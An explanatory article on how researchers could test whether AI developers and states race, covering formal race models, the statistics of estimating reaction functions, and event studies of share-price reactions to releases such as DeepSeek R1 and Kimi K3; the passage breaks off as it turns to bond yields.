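# Testing whether AI developers and states race: research designs and what they can identify

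## What race models predict and what an outsider can measure

Economists and political scientists use the term "AI race" for a situation in which companies or states developing artificial intelligence go faster, or take less care, because others are doing the same. Formal models of such races are more than a decade old and draw on earlier economic work on patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. The subject has since moved into policy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin from the usual objection to that proposal, that a firm which slows down may hand the lead to a rival.

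People inside the companies often talk as if the race were a fact. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, saying "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Gao may well be right, but he had signed a petition for a slowdown, and his remark is evidence of what one insider believes. It doesn't show that OpenAI would be slower without its rivals.

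Here, a race hypothesis is a testable claim that a developer or state changes its speed or its safety effort because of what a rival does or seems likely to do. To test it, researchers have to ask whether the developer or state would have acted differently had its rival not moved. Nobody can observe the same company in the same month both with and without a rival's launch, so every research design has to find a substitute for the missing comparison. Identification means showing that the data could have come from a response to the rival and not from some other cause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes the direct evidence on race models as limited. In its own experiment, participants chose the unsafe option more often after an opponent had done so.

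### Competing, speeding up and cutting safety

Arguments about AI races often treat three claims as one: that rivals compete, that they speed up in response to each other, and that they cut back on safety in response to each other.

Competition is the easiest to establish because it requires only that customers, investors or governments choose among several developers. Two companies can compete for the same customers while each follows its own product cycle, a schedule for training, testing and launching models that does not depend on what rivals do.

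Developer A speeds up in response to developer B if it launches sooner, or puts more computing power into research, than it would have done had B stood still. It does not follow that A also cuts safety. A company under pressure can buy more chips or move engineers from a consumer product without changing its safety testing. It can also cut testing without launching any sooner, if testing wasn't what was delaying the launch. We can infer that a faster developer is less safe only if speed and safety draw on one fixed budget, and the models differ on whether they do.

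Studies of states face the added problem that one side may be racing while the other is not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes an American narrative in which the United States and China are already racing. In 2024 a commission that reports to the US Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Yet the same paper concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." If that is right, a race hypothesis could fit American behaviour but not Chinese behaviour, and a single verdict on "the US–China race" would hide the difference.

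### What the models predict

Most later work responds to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016). Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, and disaster follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The parameter e, which the paper calls enmity, is what a team loses when a rival succeeds instead, and it is the model's closest equivalent to the size of the prize.

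Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. With μ = e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent.

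When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up (again up to 1). At full enmity, a leader who is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40 percent chance of disaster, and one who is only 0.1 ahead accepts 90 percent. So the model predicts that teams take less care when they have more rivals, a closer rival or more at stake. However, extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against more rivals.

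In this model, going faster means taking less care. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) keeps that trade-off but gives each firm resources to divide between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they devote more of it to speed, which raises both total speed and the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they race for AGI even though its expected value to them is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms race "because other firms are racing", since a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part.

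In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on risk changes sign at the critical number of firms. With few competitors, more resources can increase safety. An observer therefore cannot infer that a well-funded developer has become less careful from its acceleration alone.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, isolates speed. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest capability available, each choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research, while safety research stays fixed at 5 percent. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of a commercial prize. A catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out the stakes of all. In equilibrium a developer accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the accumulated hazard by at least

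Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ the degree to which a month's head start improves the odds. A common rule binding all of them would require only r. In Gan's baseline of three developers the two thresholds are 8.3 percent and 0.25 percent a month.

The formula predicts that the research share rises with the number of developers and the size of the prize. The share is 11 percent with two developers, 50 percent with three and 95 percent, the ceiling, with four. With three developers, raising the prize's share of the stakes from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75 raises the research share from about 8 to 50 to 95 percent. Gan compares developers who start level, so it does not trace a changing lead. The algebra still implies that closeness matters, because at the baseline prize the reward for gaining a month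 is largest when a developer's chance of winning is one in three, and it shrinks towards zero as winning or losing becomes certain.

The prediction about the number of developers depends on what new entrants add to the industry's total hazard. Gan's baseline holds that hazard constant at a given research share, however many developers there are. If each newcomer instead adds its own fixed hazard, research shares can fall once there are more than three developers, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. A finding that entry did not speed up the incumbents would therefore count against the baseline but not against the alternative.

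None of these figures is an estimate of what real companies do. Gan takes the 50 percent research share from a published scenario and sets κ so that the model reproduces it. Gan notes that one observed research share reveals only the product κπ. Even an outsider with a developer's true computing accounts could not tell a large prize from a strong advantage to arriving first.

### Where the predictions change sign

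Race models differ most on the effect of openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give a disaster probability of zero when no team knows any team's capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when every team knows all capabilities. Ignorance is always the safest case, but public knowledge is not always more dangerous than private knowledge. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the probability is 78 percent under private knowledge and 67 percent under public knowledge.

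Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced the result to the earlier model's extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees a win. In their own model, a lead only makes winning more likely, and decisiveness is the strength of that link. When capabilities are public, rivals who learn that they are far apart relax, while those who learn that they are close cut corners on safety. The second effect dominates only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private.

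Fudenberg and Koh also reach a result that favors transparency, but by a different argument. In their model, two firms choose their speed continuously, and both face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable firm is above a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. In the "pacing equilibrium", the firm behind runs at full speed, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. When the two firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both hold back. If new capabilities stay hidden for some time before deployment, a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

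Gan's model uses openness in a different sense, in which developers publish their capability findings immediately. They all work from the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead, and research slows to the pace a common rule would set. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real releases come late, companies hold some research back, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The contradiction arises partly because "transparency" can mean three separate things: knowing how far ahead a rival is, noticing quickly that it has broken a restraint, and receiving its research results. A disclosure law or the release of a model may change one without the others. A study that reported the effect of "transparency" on racing without saying which of these had changed would not test any of the models. The substantive disagreement is over how much a small lead is worth, an empirical question on which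 very little public data exists.

The models also differ on how developers respond to a rival's restraint. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, when N developers start nearly level, the others slow down only if the prize exceeds N(N − 2) times the value a developer keeps without winning it. With two developers, that cutoff is zero, so the other always slows down. With three, the prize must exceed 3 times that value, and with four, 8 times. Below the cutoff, the others speed up.

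A race model can also allow more than one outcome. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of risk, so identical firms in identical conditions might do either. At those levels, observing either a race or restraint would not refute the theory.

### From prediction to observation

The table pairs each main prediction with the measurement that would test it. The third column lists what outsiders can usually measure, which is mostly a proxy, an observable stand-in for a quantity that can't be seen from outside the company.

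| Prediction | Ideal measurement | Available in public | Rival explanation that predicts the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More rivals make each developer faster | One developer's research computing with and without an extra rival, all else equal | Number of frontier developers, release dates, total capital spending | Cheaper chips let new firms in and speed up the old ones |
| A closer rival means less safety | The gap as the leader perceives it, and its safety effort before and after the gap changes | Test scores of released models, published safety reports | A new training method narrows the gap and shortens everyone's schedule, testing included |
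| Knowledge of a rival's progress changes safety effort (sign disputed) | What each developer knew on each date, and the safety decisions it then took | Launches, leaks, disclosure rules | A rival's success shows that a technique works, which changes plans even without any wish to win |
| A larger prize means faster development | Each developer's own estimate of what first place is worth over second | Valuations, revenue | Investors' money buys computing power whatever rivals do |
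| The leader holds back and the follower runs at full speed | Internal capabilities and research computing of both | Capabilities of released models | Copying costs less than discovering, so followers gain ground without trying harder |
| If one developer slows, its rivals slow too | Rivals' research computing after a delay that had nothing to do with them | Announced pauses, late launches | One alarming incident leads several developers to pause |

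The second column consists almost entirely of beliefs, internal allocations and dates of private decisions. Release dates and test scores are far easier to collect, but a company can choose to release a model months after it has the capability. The safety predictions are the hardest to check, because a published safety report can show which tests a developer ran but not which others it would have run with another month.

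### Estimating how one developer reacts to another

Suppose that the measurement problem were solved and a researcher had accurate monthly figures for the pace of developers A and B. A reaction function is the rule that says how one actor's choice changes with a rival's, other things equal. Its simplest form, close to the equations that Lewis Fry Richardson wrote for arms races, is

x_A = b·x_B + u + e_A

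Here x_A and x_B are the two developers' paces, measured as departures from their averages. The slope b is the quantity of interest. If b is 0.3, A speeds up by 0.3 units for every unit B speeds up. The term e_A collects A's private reasons for going faster or slower, such as a failed training run. The term u is a common shock, an event that changes both developers' paces at once. The standard example is a new chip generation.

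The natural first step is to regress A's pace on B's, that is, to find the slope of the straight line that best fits the monthly figures. Suppose that b is in fact zero. A ignores B, B ignores A, and each is simply the common shock plus its own noise:

x_A = u + e_A and x_B = u + e_B

The regression slope is the covariance of the two paces divided by the variance of B's pace. If the noise terms are independent of each other and of u, the two paces share only u, so their covariance is the variance of u. The variance of B's pace is the variance of u plus the variance of e_B. If u and both noise terms each have a variance of 1, the slope is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so two developers who pay no attention to each other appear to match half of each other's changes in pace.

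A longer data series would only make the wrong answer more precise. Controlling for known common shocks would help only partly. If a researcher could account for half the variance of u, the false slope would still be 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, and nobody has a complete list of the shocks that affect the whole industry. Using B's pace in earlier months would not solve the problem either, because a chip generation or an investment boom affects both companies for a long time.

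The second difficulty, which economists call simultaneity, would remain even if there were no common shocks. B may be reacting to A:

x_B = c·x_A + u + e_B

If u is zero, A ignores B (b = 0), and B matches half of A's changes (c = 0.5), then regressing A's pace on B's gives 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4. This strong link is real, but it exists because B responds to A, while the regression makes it look as if A responds to B.

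With both problems present, the regression slope can even have the wrong sign. If each developer slows slightly when the other speeds up, with b and c both at −0.2, and the model again includes a common shock as variable as each private noise term, the slope is about +0.14. This case matters because Gan's model allows a negative reaction whenever the prize is small enough.

To recover b, a researcher needs a variable, z, that changes B's pace for reasons unrelated to A's pace. It enters B's equation as an added term, d·z. Solving the two equations together shows that a one-unit change in z moves B's pace by d/(1 − bc) and A's by bd/(1 − bc). Dividing A's response by B's gives b. If a flood at a construction site cut B's pace by 10 units and A's then fell by 3, the estimate of b would be 0.3.

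The calculation works only if z affects B's pace, is unrelated to u and e_A, and affects A only through B's pace. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A flood that delayed B's data centre might free up chips for A to buy, which would speed A up for reasons unrelated to racing. A safety scandal at B would be a worse choice for z, because it could also lead regulators to scrutinize A. A must also learn of the delay and must not have planned around it beforehand. Under a race hypothesis, A responds to the moves it expects from B as well as to actual ones, so it may have reacted months before anything visible happened.

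An estimate obtained this way would be about speed. Testing the claim about safety requires a second equation, with A's safety effort on the left and a separate slope on B's pace. The first estimate doesn't determine that slope.

The slope can also vary with the size of the change. In Gan's baseline, three developers each put 50 percent of their computing power into research, compared with 0.33 percent if the prize did not depend on speed, so they are racing in the ordinary sense. But the baseline prize is exactly at the cutoff between one developer's restraint making the others slow down and making them speed up, so a small change in one developer's pace has no effect on the others. Larger changes do have an effect. If one developer cuts its research share to 10 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 46 percent, and if it cuts to 0.06 percent, they cut to 35 percent. A study of a brief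 delay at one company could therefore find almost no reaction in an industry where the race accounted for nearly all of the speed.

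## How share prices react when a rival releases a model

Outsiders can see share prices every trading day, unlike the amount of computing power a developer puts into research each month. If investors think a rival's new model will cost a company money, the company's shares should fall when the news arrives. An event study measures the fall by comparing a share's return around the date of an event with the return investors could have expected without the event.

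Economists have used this method, or looser versions of it, on several dozen model releases. Two of them, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, coincided with especially large falls in share prices. Both models came from Chinese developers and are open-weight, meaning that others can download the trained parameters and run them.

### The steps of an event study

The researcher first chooses the event date, called day 0, and the event window, the days over which to measure the effect. The window (0,+5) runs from day 0 through the fifth trading day after it.

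The next step is to work out how the share normally moves. The market model does this with a straight line fitted to daily returns from before the event:

R_i = α + β·R_m + ε

Here R_i is the share's return on a given day and R_m is the return on a market index. The slope β, called beta, is the number of percentage points the share usually moves when the index moves by one. The intercept α is the share's average daily drift, which is close to zero, and ε is the part of the return that the index doesn't explain. The days used to fit the model should end well before the event, so that early rumours don't distort the fit. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before each release.

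The abnormal return is the actual return minus the one the fitted line predicts:

AR = R_i − (α + β·R_m)

Adding up the abnormal returns for every day in the window gives the cumulative abnormal return.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports, for example, that shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17.0 percent between the close on Friday 24 January 2025 and the close on Monday 27 January, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.5 percent. If Nvidia's beta is 2 and its α is zero, the market accounts for a fall of 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 percent, and the abnormal return is −17.0 + 3.0 = −14.0 percent.

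The last step is to test whether chance could explain an abnormal return of that size. The usual measure is the t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance error). By convention, values beyond about ±2 count as statistically significant, because chance alone produces them roughly one time in twenty. If Nvidia's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 3 percent (an assumed figure, like the beta), the t-statistic is −14/3, or about −4.7.

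A longer window makes the test weaker. The standard deviation of the chance error grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching 7.3 percent over six days. If the other five days brought no net abnormal return, the same 14 percent fall would give a t-statistic of only −1.9.

In a study of many releases, the researcher averages the cumulative abnormal returns and divides the average by its standard error. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the releases are independent events, which is doubtful when they come only days apart.

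### Which index to compare with

The −14 percent figure depends on the S&P 500 being the right comparison. The table repeats the calculation with other indices from Taboga's data. The betas are assumed, and are smaller for indices that behave more like Nvidia.

| Index | Index return | Assumed beta | Predicted return for Nvidia | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | 2.0 | −3.0% | −14.0% |
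| Nasdaq 100 (large, mostly technology companies) | −3.0% | 1.5 | −4.5% | −12.5% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | 1.2 | −10.9% | −6.1% |
| Datastream World Semiconductors | −12.0% | 1.2 | −14.4% | −2.6% |

A researcher could therefore report a very large effect or almost none from the same 17 percent fall in Nvidia's shares. Estimates that use a chip index as the benchmark are small partly because the index contains other companies that fell on the same news. If R1 led investors to expect lower demand for all AI chips, subtracting the return on chip shares removes most of the effect the study is looking for. The remainder shows only whether Nvidia did worse than other chipmakers.

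Nvidia is also part of these indices, so its own fall lowers the benchmark. If it makes up 6 percent of the S&P 500, its 17 percent fall took 1.0 percentage point off the index, and the other companies together fell only about 0.5 percent. With a beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return is −16 percent measured against those companies, instead of −14 percent against the full index. The distortion grows with the company's weight in the index. If Nvidia made up 20 percent of a chip index, its fall would take 3.4 percentage points off that index.

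A cleaner benchmark would leave out Nvidia and every other company that R1 could plausibly affect. But a benchmark with no chip companies cannot remove the effect of chip news unrelated to R1. Nvidia's fall was large enough to show up against any broad index, but for a company that fell by 3 or 4 percent, the choice of benchmark could decide the result.

### R1 and Kimi K3 side by side

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares the two releases using price changes, without fitting a market model. He measures each change from the close on the first day of the window to the close on the last, so the R1 window covers one trading day's movement and the Kimi K3 window two.

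| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Datastream World | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| Datastream World Technology | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| Datastream World Semiconductors | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| SOX | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
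| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (pre-IPO futures) | no price | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (pre-IPO futures) | no price | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | no price | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no price | −35.1% |

The main American indices fell by almost the same amount both times. Chipmakers' shares fell the most in 2025, but in 2026 the largest falls were at Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese laboratories that compete directly with Moonshot.

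Taboga's explanation is that the two releases carried different economic news. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. It also said that training R1's underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 was $79 million. If frontier AI was that cheap to build and run, developers might need far fewer chips. Analysts later questioned DeepSeek's figures, which were mostly self-reported, but investors in January had to react to the claims as they stood.

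Kimi K3 added one more credible supplier near the frontier but brought no surprise about costs. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but well above some slightly weaker models. A standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run on Kimi K3 and $3,443 on GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu had the most to lose from the new competitor, since its GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until then. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also run large AI laboratories, but they have other businesses to rely on, and their shares barely fell or rose.

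The contrast is weakened by the lack of 2025 prices for Zhipu and MiniMax, whose shares might also have collapsed after R1. But the pattern also changed among companies with prices in both windows. Nvidia fell much less the second time, and Meta went from a gain to a loss. With an assumed beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return in July 2026 was −1.6 percent over two days, well within ordinary noise.

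Other news also moved markets in both windows. Companies were reporting earnings each time, and in July 2026 semiconductor shares were falling more generally while the war between the United States and Iran re-escalated. Taboga points out that such news could have added to or offset the effect of a release, so the observed falls are not even upper limits on that effect. If good earnings were lifting a share on the same day, the release may have lowered its price by more than the observed change. He calls the figures unadjusted returns and does not claim that the releases caused them.

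That caution is right for the indices and for Nvidia in 2026, but it matters less for Zhipu. The world index fell 1.7 percent, so even a beta of 3 would explain only about 5 percentage points of Zhipu's 35 percent fall, and it is hard to see how a war would cause such a fall while Xiaomi gained. News specific to Zhipu could still have contributed.

### Comparing companies and averaging releases

One way to separate a release's effect from market-wide news is to compare companies the release should affect with companies it should not. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, did this for 3,474 listed American companies around the release of R1. The preliminary paper classes 733 of them as highly exposed to generative AI because someone mentioned the subject on their earnings calls in 2023 or 2024. The main sample leaves out AI providers and hardware companies because Zhao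 wanted to know what cheap open-weight AI was worth to companies that would use it.

Zhao calculated abnormal returns with the Fama–French three-factor model, which extends the market model to account for differences in returns between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares. Over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January, exposed companies gained 1.2 percent relative to the others. That difference comes to roughly $200 billion, given the exposed companies' combined value of about $16.7 trillion. Its t-statistic was 2.63 with controls for company characteristics and industry, compared with 6.80 without most of those controls.

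The excluded companies, which were AI providers such as Microsoft and Alphabet along with computer and chip companies, had an average abnormal return of −4.6 percent. Some of the detailed results also fit Zhao's account. Gains were larger for companies with tighter finances, which would benefit most from a free model, and for research-intensive companies, which might prefer to keep their data in-house.

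Two placebo tests found no effect. One used the days before the release. The other replaced mentions of generative AI with mentions of tariffs, a sensible check because Donald Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1. These results make a general market movement a less likely explanation, but the returns for all 3,474 companies cover the same six days, so anything else that week that favoured companies interested in AI would produce the same result. Zhao also accepts that the returns alone can't rule out a burst of enthusiasm for anything connected with AI.

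Averaging over many releases helps with that problem, because unrelated news is unlikely to recur on every date. Borri and colleagues collected 29 releases by five frontier providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 by other developers, between March 2024 and March 2026. They measured AI use by growth in the tokens, spending and users on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models. A company's "AI beta" is how much its shares rise with that measure over 13 weeks, after allowing for the market. For each release, they calculated the return on a portfolio that buys the fifth of companies with the highest AI betas and bets against the fifth with the lowest.

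The table gives the average return on that portfolio in percent, with t-statistics in brackets. The five-factor model adds profitability and investment to the three factors, and momentum is the tendency of shares that have recently outperformed to keep outperforming.

| Adjustment | Frontier (−1,+1) | Frontier (0,+1) | Frontier (0,+5) | Other (−1,+1) | Other (0,+1) | Other (0,+5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
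| None | 1.13 (2.59) | 0.70 (1.95) | 1.73 (3.31) | 0.46 (1.49) | 0.38 (1.58) | 0.98 (2.60) |
| Market model | 1.09 (2.21) | 0.68 (1.78) | 1.23 (2.12) | 0.29 (0.86) | 0.19 (0.78) | 0.71 (1.75) |
| Three factors | 0.79 (1.79) | 0.48 (1.40) | 0.73 (1.37) | 0.24 (0.99) | 0.14 (0.75) | 0.43 (1.37) |
| Five factors | 0.80 (1.86) | 0.53 (1.64) | 0.75 (1.39) | 0.07 (0.28) | 0.10 (0.54) | 0.24 (0.71) |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.61 (1.62) | 0.45 (1.53) | 0.93 (1.80) | 0.28 (1.19) | 0.15 (0.86) | 0.25 (0.72) |

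Every estimate is positive, so companies with high AI betas (those whose shares rise with AI use) tended to gain when a new model came out. The headline estimate is 1.7 percent over the longest window, but only four of the fifteen frontier estimates have a t-statistic above 2, and none does once the adjustment goes beyond the market model. Momentum is a particular concern because these companies had already been outperforming and might have kept doing so without a release.

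Borri and colleagues describe the response to other developers' releases as more muted. The averages are smaller, but the difference between the two groups of releases may be due to chance. For the longest window with the fullest adjustment, the table implies standard errors of about 0.52 and 0.35. If the two groups were independent, the 0.68-point difference would have a t-statistic of only about 1.1.

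More than a third of the unadjusted three-day gain came on the day before a frontier release. That day's return, calculated by subtracting the (0,+1) return from the (−1,+1) return, was 0.42 percentage points. Investors may have heard of the launches in advance, or developers may happen to launch when AI shares are already rising. The same portfolio also gained in weeks without frontier releases. Borri and colleagues found that it earned an average of 0.34 percent a week in those weeks, compared with 0.60 percent a week over the whole period.

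A more basic limit is that the study doesn't measure how Alphabet's shares react to a launch by OpenAI, because it pools every launch and never separates a developer from its rivals. Its result is about which companies investors expect to gain as AI spreads, and the companies with high AI betas are mostly not AI developers. Retailers had the highest average AI beta of any industry and health companies the lowest, while the technology sector was slightly below zero.

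### Choosing the date

R1 shows how hard it can be to pin down the day news arrived. DeepSeek published the $5.6 million training cost on 27 December 2024, in a report on the earlier model it built R1 from. It released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, when American stock exchanges were closed for a holiday. On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares crashed the next day, a month after DeepSeek published the cost figure and a week after it released the model.

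Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for adoption data and outside analyses to circulate, and sets his window accordingly. He acknowledges that the window's exact start and end are somewhat arbitrary. Borri and colleagues list both 20 January (the release) and 27 January ("market recognition") in their calendar, but their tests use only the release date.

That choice affects the results because it determines which windows include the crash. With day 0 on the first trading day after the holiday, the (−1,+1) and (0,+1) windows end on 22 January and miss the crash, while the (0,+5) window runs to 28 January and includes it. The crash also falls within windows for two releases in the comparison group, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro on 22 January and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max on 28 January. One day's trading therefore affects both sides of the comparison between frontier and other releases.

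A researcher who moves the event date to 27 January because investors reacted that day is using the outcome to choose the test. Suppose a release has no effect and a share's abnormal returns are pure noise. A researcher who tests one day, fixed in advance, will find a significant result 5 percent of the time. Testing the most extreme of the five trading days from 21 to 27 January raises that chance to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent.

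In a study of many releases, the bias can make a nonexistent effect look highly significant. Suppose that for each of 29 releases the researcher picks whichever of five days has the highest return. With normally distributed noise and no real effect, the average chosen return is about 1.16 standard deviations above zero, and an ordinary test would give a t-statistic of about 9. Borri and colleagues avoid this by always using the release date, though they may miss a delayed reaction.

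Selection can't explain the size of Nvidia's fall. An abnormal return of −14 percent would be extraordinary on any of the five days, so something clearly changed investors' minds on or just before 27 January. But a researcher who works backwards from a crash will often find an AI release to blame. Borri and colleagues' calendar lists 65 releases in about two years. If they fell at random, the seven days before any given date would include at least one release nearly half the time.

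The case that R1 caused the fall in share prices rests on other evidence, mainly market commentary at the time and the fact that companies that sell computing hardware lost the most. That case is fairly strong, but it would be much weaker for an ordinary release followed a week later by a 3 percent fall.

Researchers might be able to date the news from search data instead of prices. Zhao ends the window on 28 January because American searches for "DeepSeek" peaked that day. But the crash had made headlines the day before, and it probably prompted many of those searches. Zhao reports similar results for a window from 24 to 28 January and for one that adds a day at either end of the original. All of these windows include 27 January, the day of the crash, so the results don't show whether exposed companies had gained before it.

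It would be better to set a rule for the event date and windows before looking at any returns. The rule might use the official release date, or the next trading day if markets are closed, with one short and one long window. For R1, this would show little if anything in the short window and a large fall in the long one, and readers could judge the delay. The longer window reduces statistical power, as the Nvidia example showed, but setting the rule in advance prevents researchers from choosing the most dramatic day.

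### What a price change can say about racing

An abnormal return, even when perfectly measured, reflects only the net change in what investors expect a company to earn. A rival's launch may lower an existing developer's value by taking its customers. It may also raise the value of every company that sells AI by persuading investors that AI will be more useful than they had thought. If the first effect is −6 percent and the second is +5 percent, the developer's share price falls by 1 percent, and an observer might conclude that the launch hardly mattered, although both effects were large.

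Share price changes in the R1 event window probably combine several effects. Meta gained 1.9 percent on the day Nvidia lost 17 percent. As an AI developer, Meta faced a new competitor, but as a large buyer of chips, it might also need fewer of them, and its price change reflects both effects.

The change in a developer's share price also reflects how investors expect it to respond to its rival. Suppose a developer's shares fall by 5 percent after a rival's launch. Investors may think that it will carry on as before and lose customers. Or they may think that it will keep its customers by bringing forward its next model and spending more on computing power, which will reduce its profits. Only the second would support a race hypothesis, but the price change is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell whether the slope of the developer's reaction function is zero or large.

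Share prices are even weaker evidence about safety. A developer that shortens its testing because a rival has launched is unlikely to announce it, so investors will probably not know to react. If they did find out, the shares might rise on the prospect of an earlier launch or fall on the risk of an accident.

Investors can also be wrong about what AI developers will do. Taboga attributes the crash in chip shares to fear that developers would buy less hardware. Nvidia's revenue then rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. It might have risen more without R1, but anyone who took the crash as evidence that AI companies would soon slow their spending would have been badly misled. Event studies of bond yields have the same weakness, because they also measure what investors expect.

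Share prices could help test the assumption, common to the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, that losing to a rival harms a developer. If a developer's shares reliably fell when a rival launched a better model, that would suggest that falling behind is expensive and that developers have a reason to race. The clearest example so far is the fall in Zhipu's shares after Kimi K3, which suggests that a single release can destroy much of the value of a company that depends on selling models.

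A small reaction would be harder to interpret. Prices respond only to surprises, so a launch that investors had expected for months may barely move them even if the stakes are high. A single model release is also far from the final prize in a race to AGI, so its effect on prices could be small even if investors thought that prize was enormous.

### Developers without a share price

The developers of most interest have generally not been publicly traded. Of the five frontier providers in Borri and colleagues' calendar, only Google, through its parent Alphabet, and Meta were publicly traded during the period. Zhao's group of AI providers consists of Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla. It omits OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models R1 most directly challenged. DeepSeek and Moonshot were private too, so these studies can't show how much investors thought the newcomers had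 gained.

The share prices of large investors in AI laboratories give an indirect signal of how a rival's release affects those laboratories. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Amazon in both. But if a stake in a laboratory makes up 5 percent of a company's value, a 20 percent fall in the laboratory's worth lowers the company's share price by only 1 percent, which is hard to distinguish from normal daily movement. The direction of the effect can also be unclear, because a strong new model from Anthropic makes Alphabet's stake more valuable but also competes with Alphabet's own models.

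Pre-IPO futures, which are contracts on the value of a company that has not yet sold shares to the public, look like a more direct measure. Cryptocurrency exchanges offer them for both OpenAI and Anthropic. During the two-day Kimi K3 window, the OpenAI contract fell 5.0 percent and the Anthropic contract fell 1.8 percent. Taboga warns that thin trading, the design of these markets and the mix of traders may limit how informative their prices are, and that their returns are not directly comparable with those on ordinary shares. A few trades can move the price by several percent in a thin market, so the 3-point gap between the two contracts is weak evidence that Kimi K3 threatened OpenAI more than Anthropic.

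Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Listing later would not make earlier releases easier to study. Borri and colleagues' procedure uses 250 trading days of history, so a researcher following it would have to wait about a year after a company's first day of trading before measuring how its share price reacted to a rival's release.

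## Drawing conclusions from a few overlapping release dates

OpenAI and Anthropic have no share prices, but researchers can look at government bonds instead. If investors believe that AI will transform the whole economy, news about AI should move the prices of assets unconnected to the industry. The July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this using 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US bond yields fell around those dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

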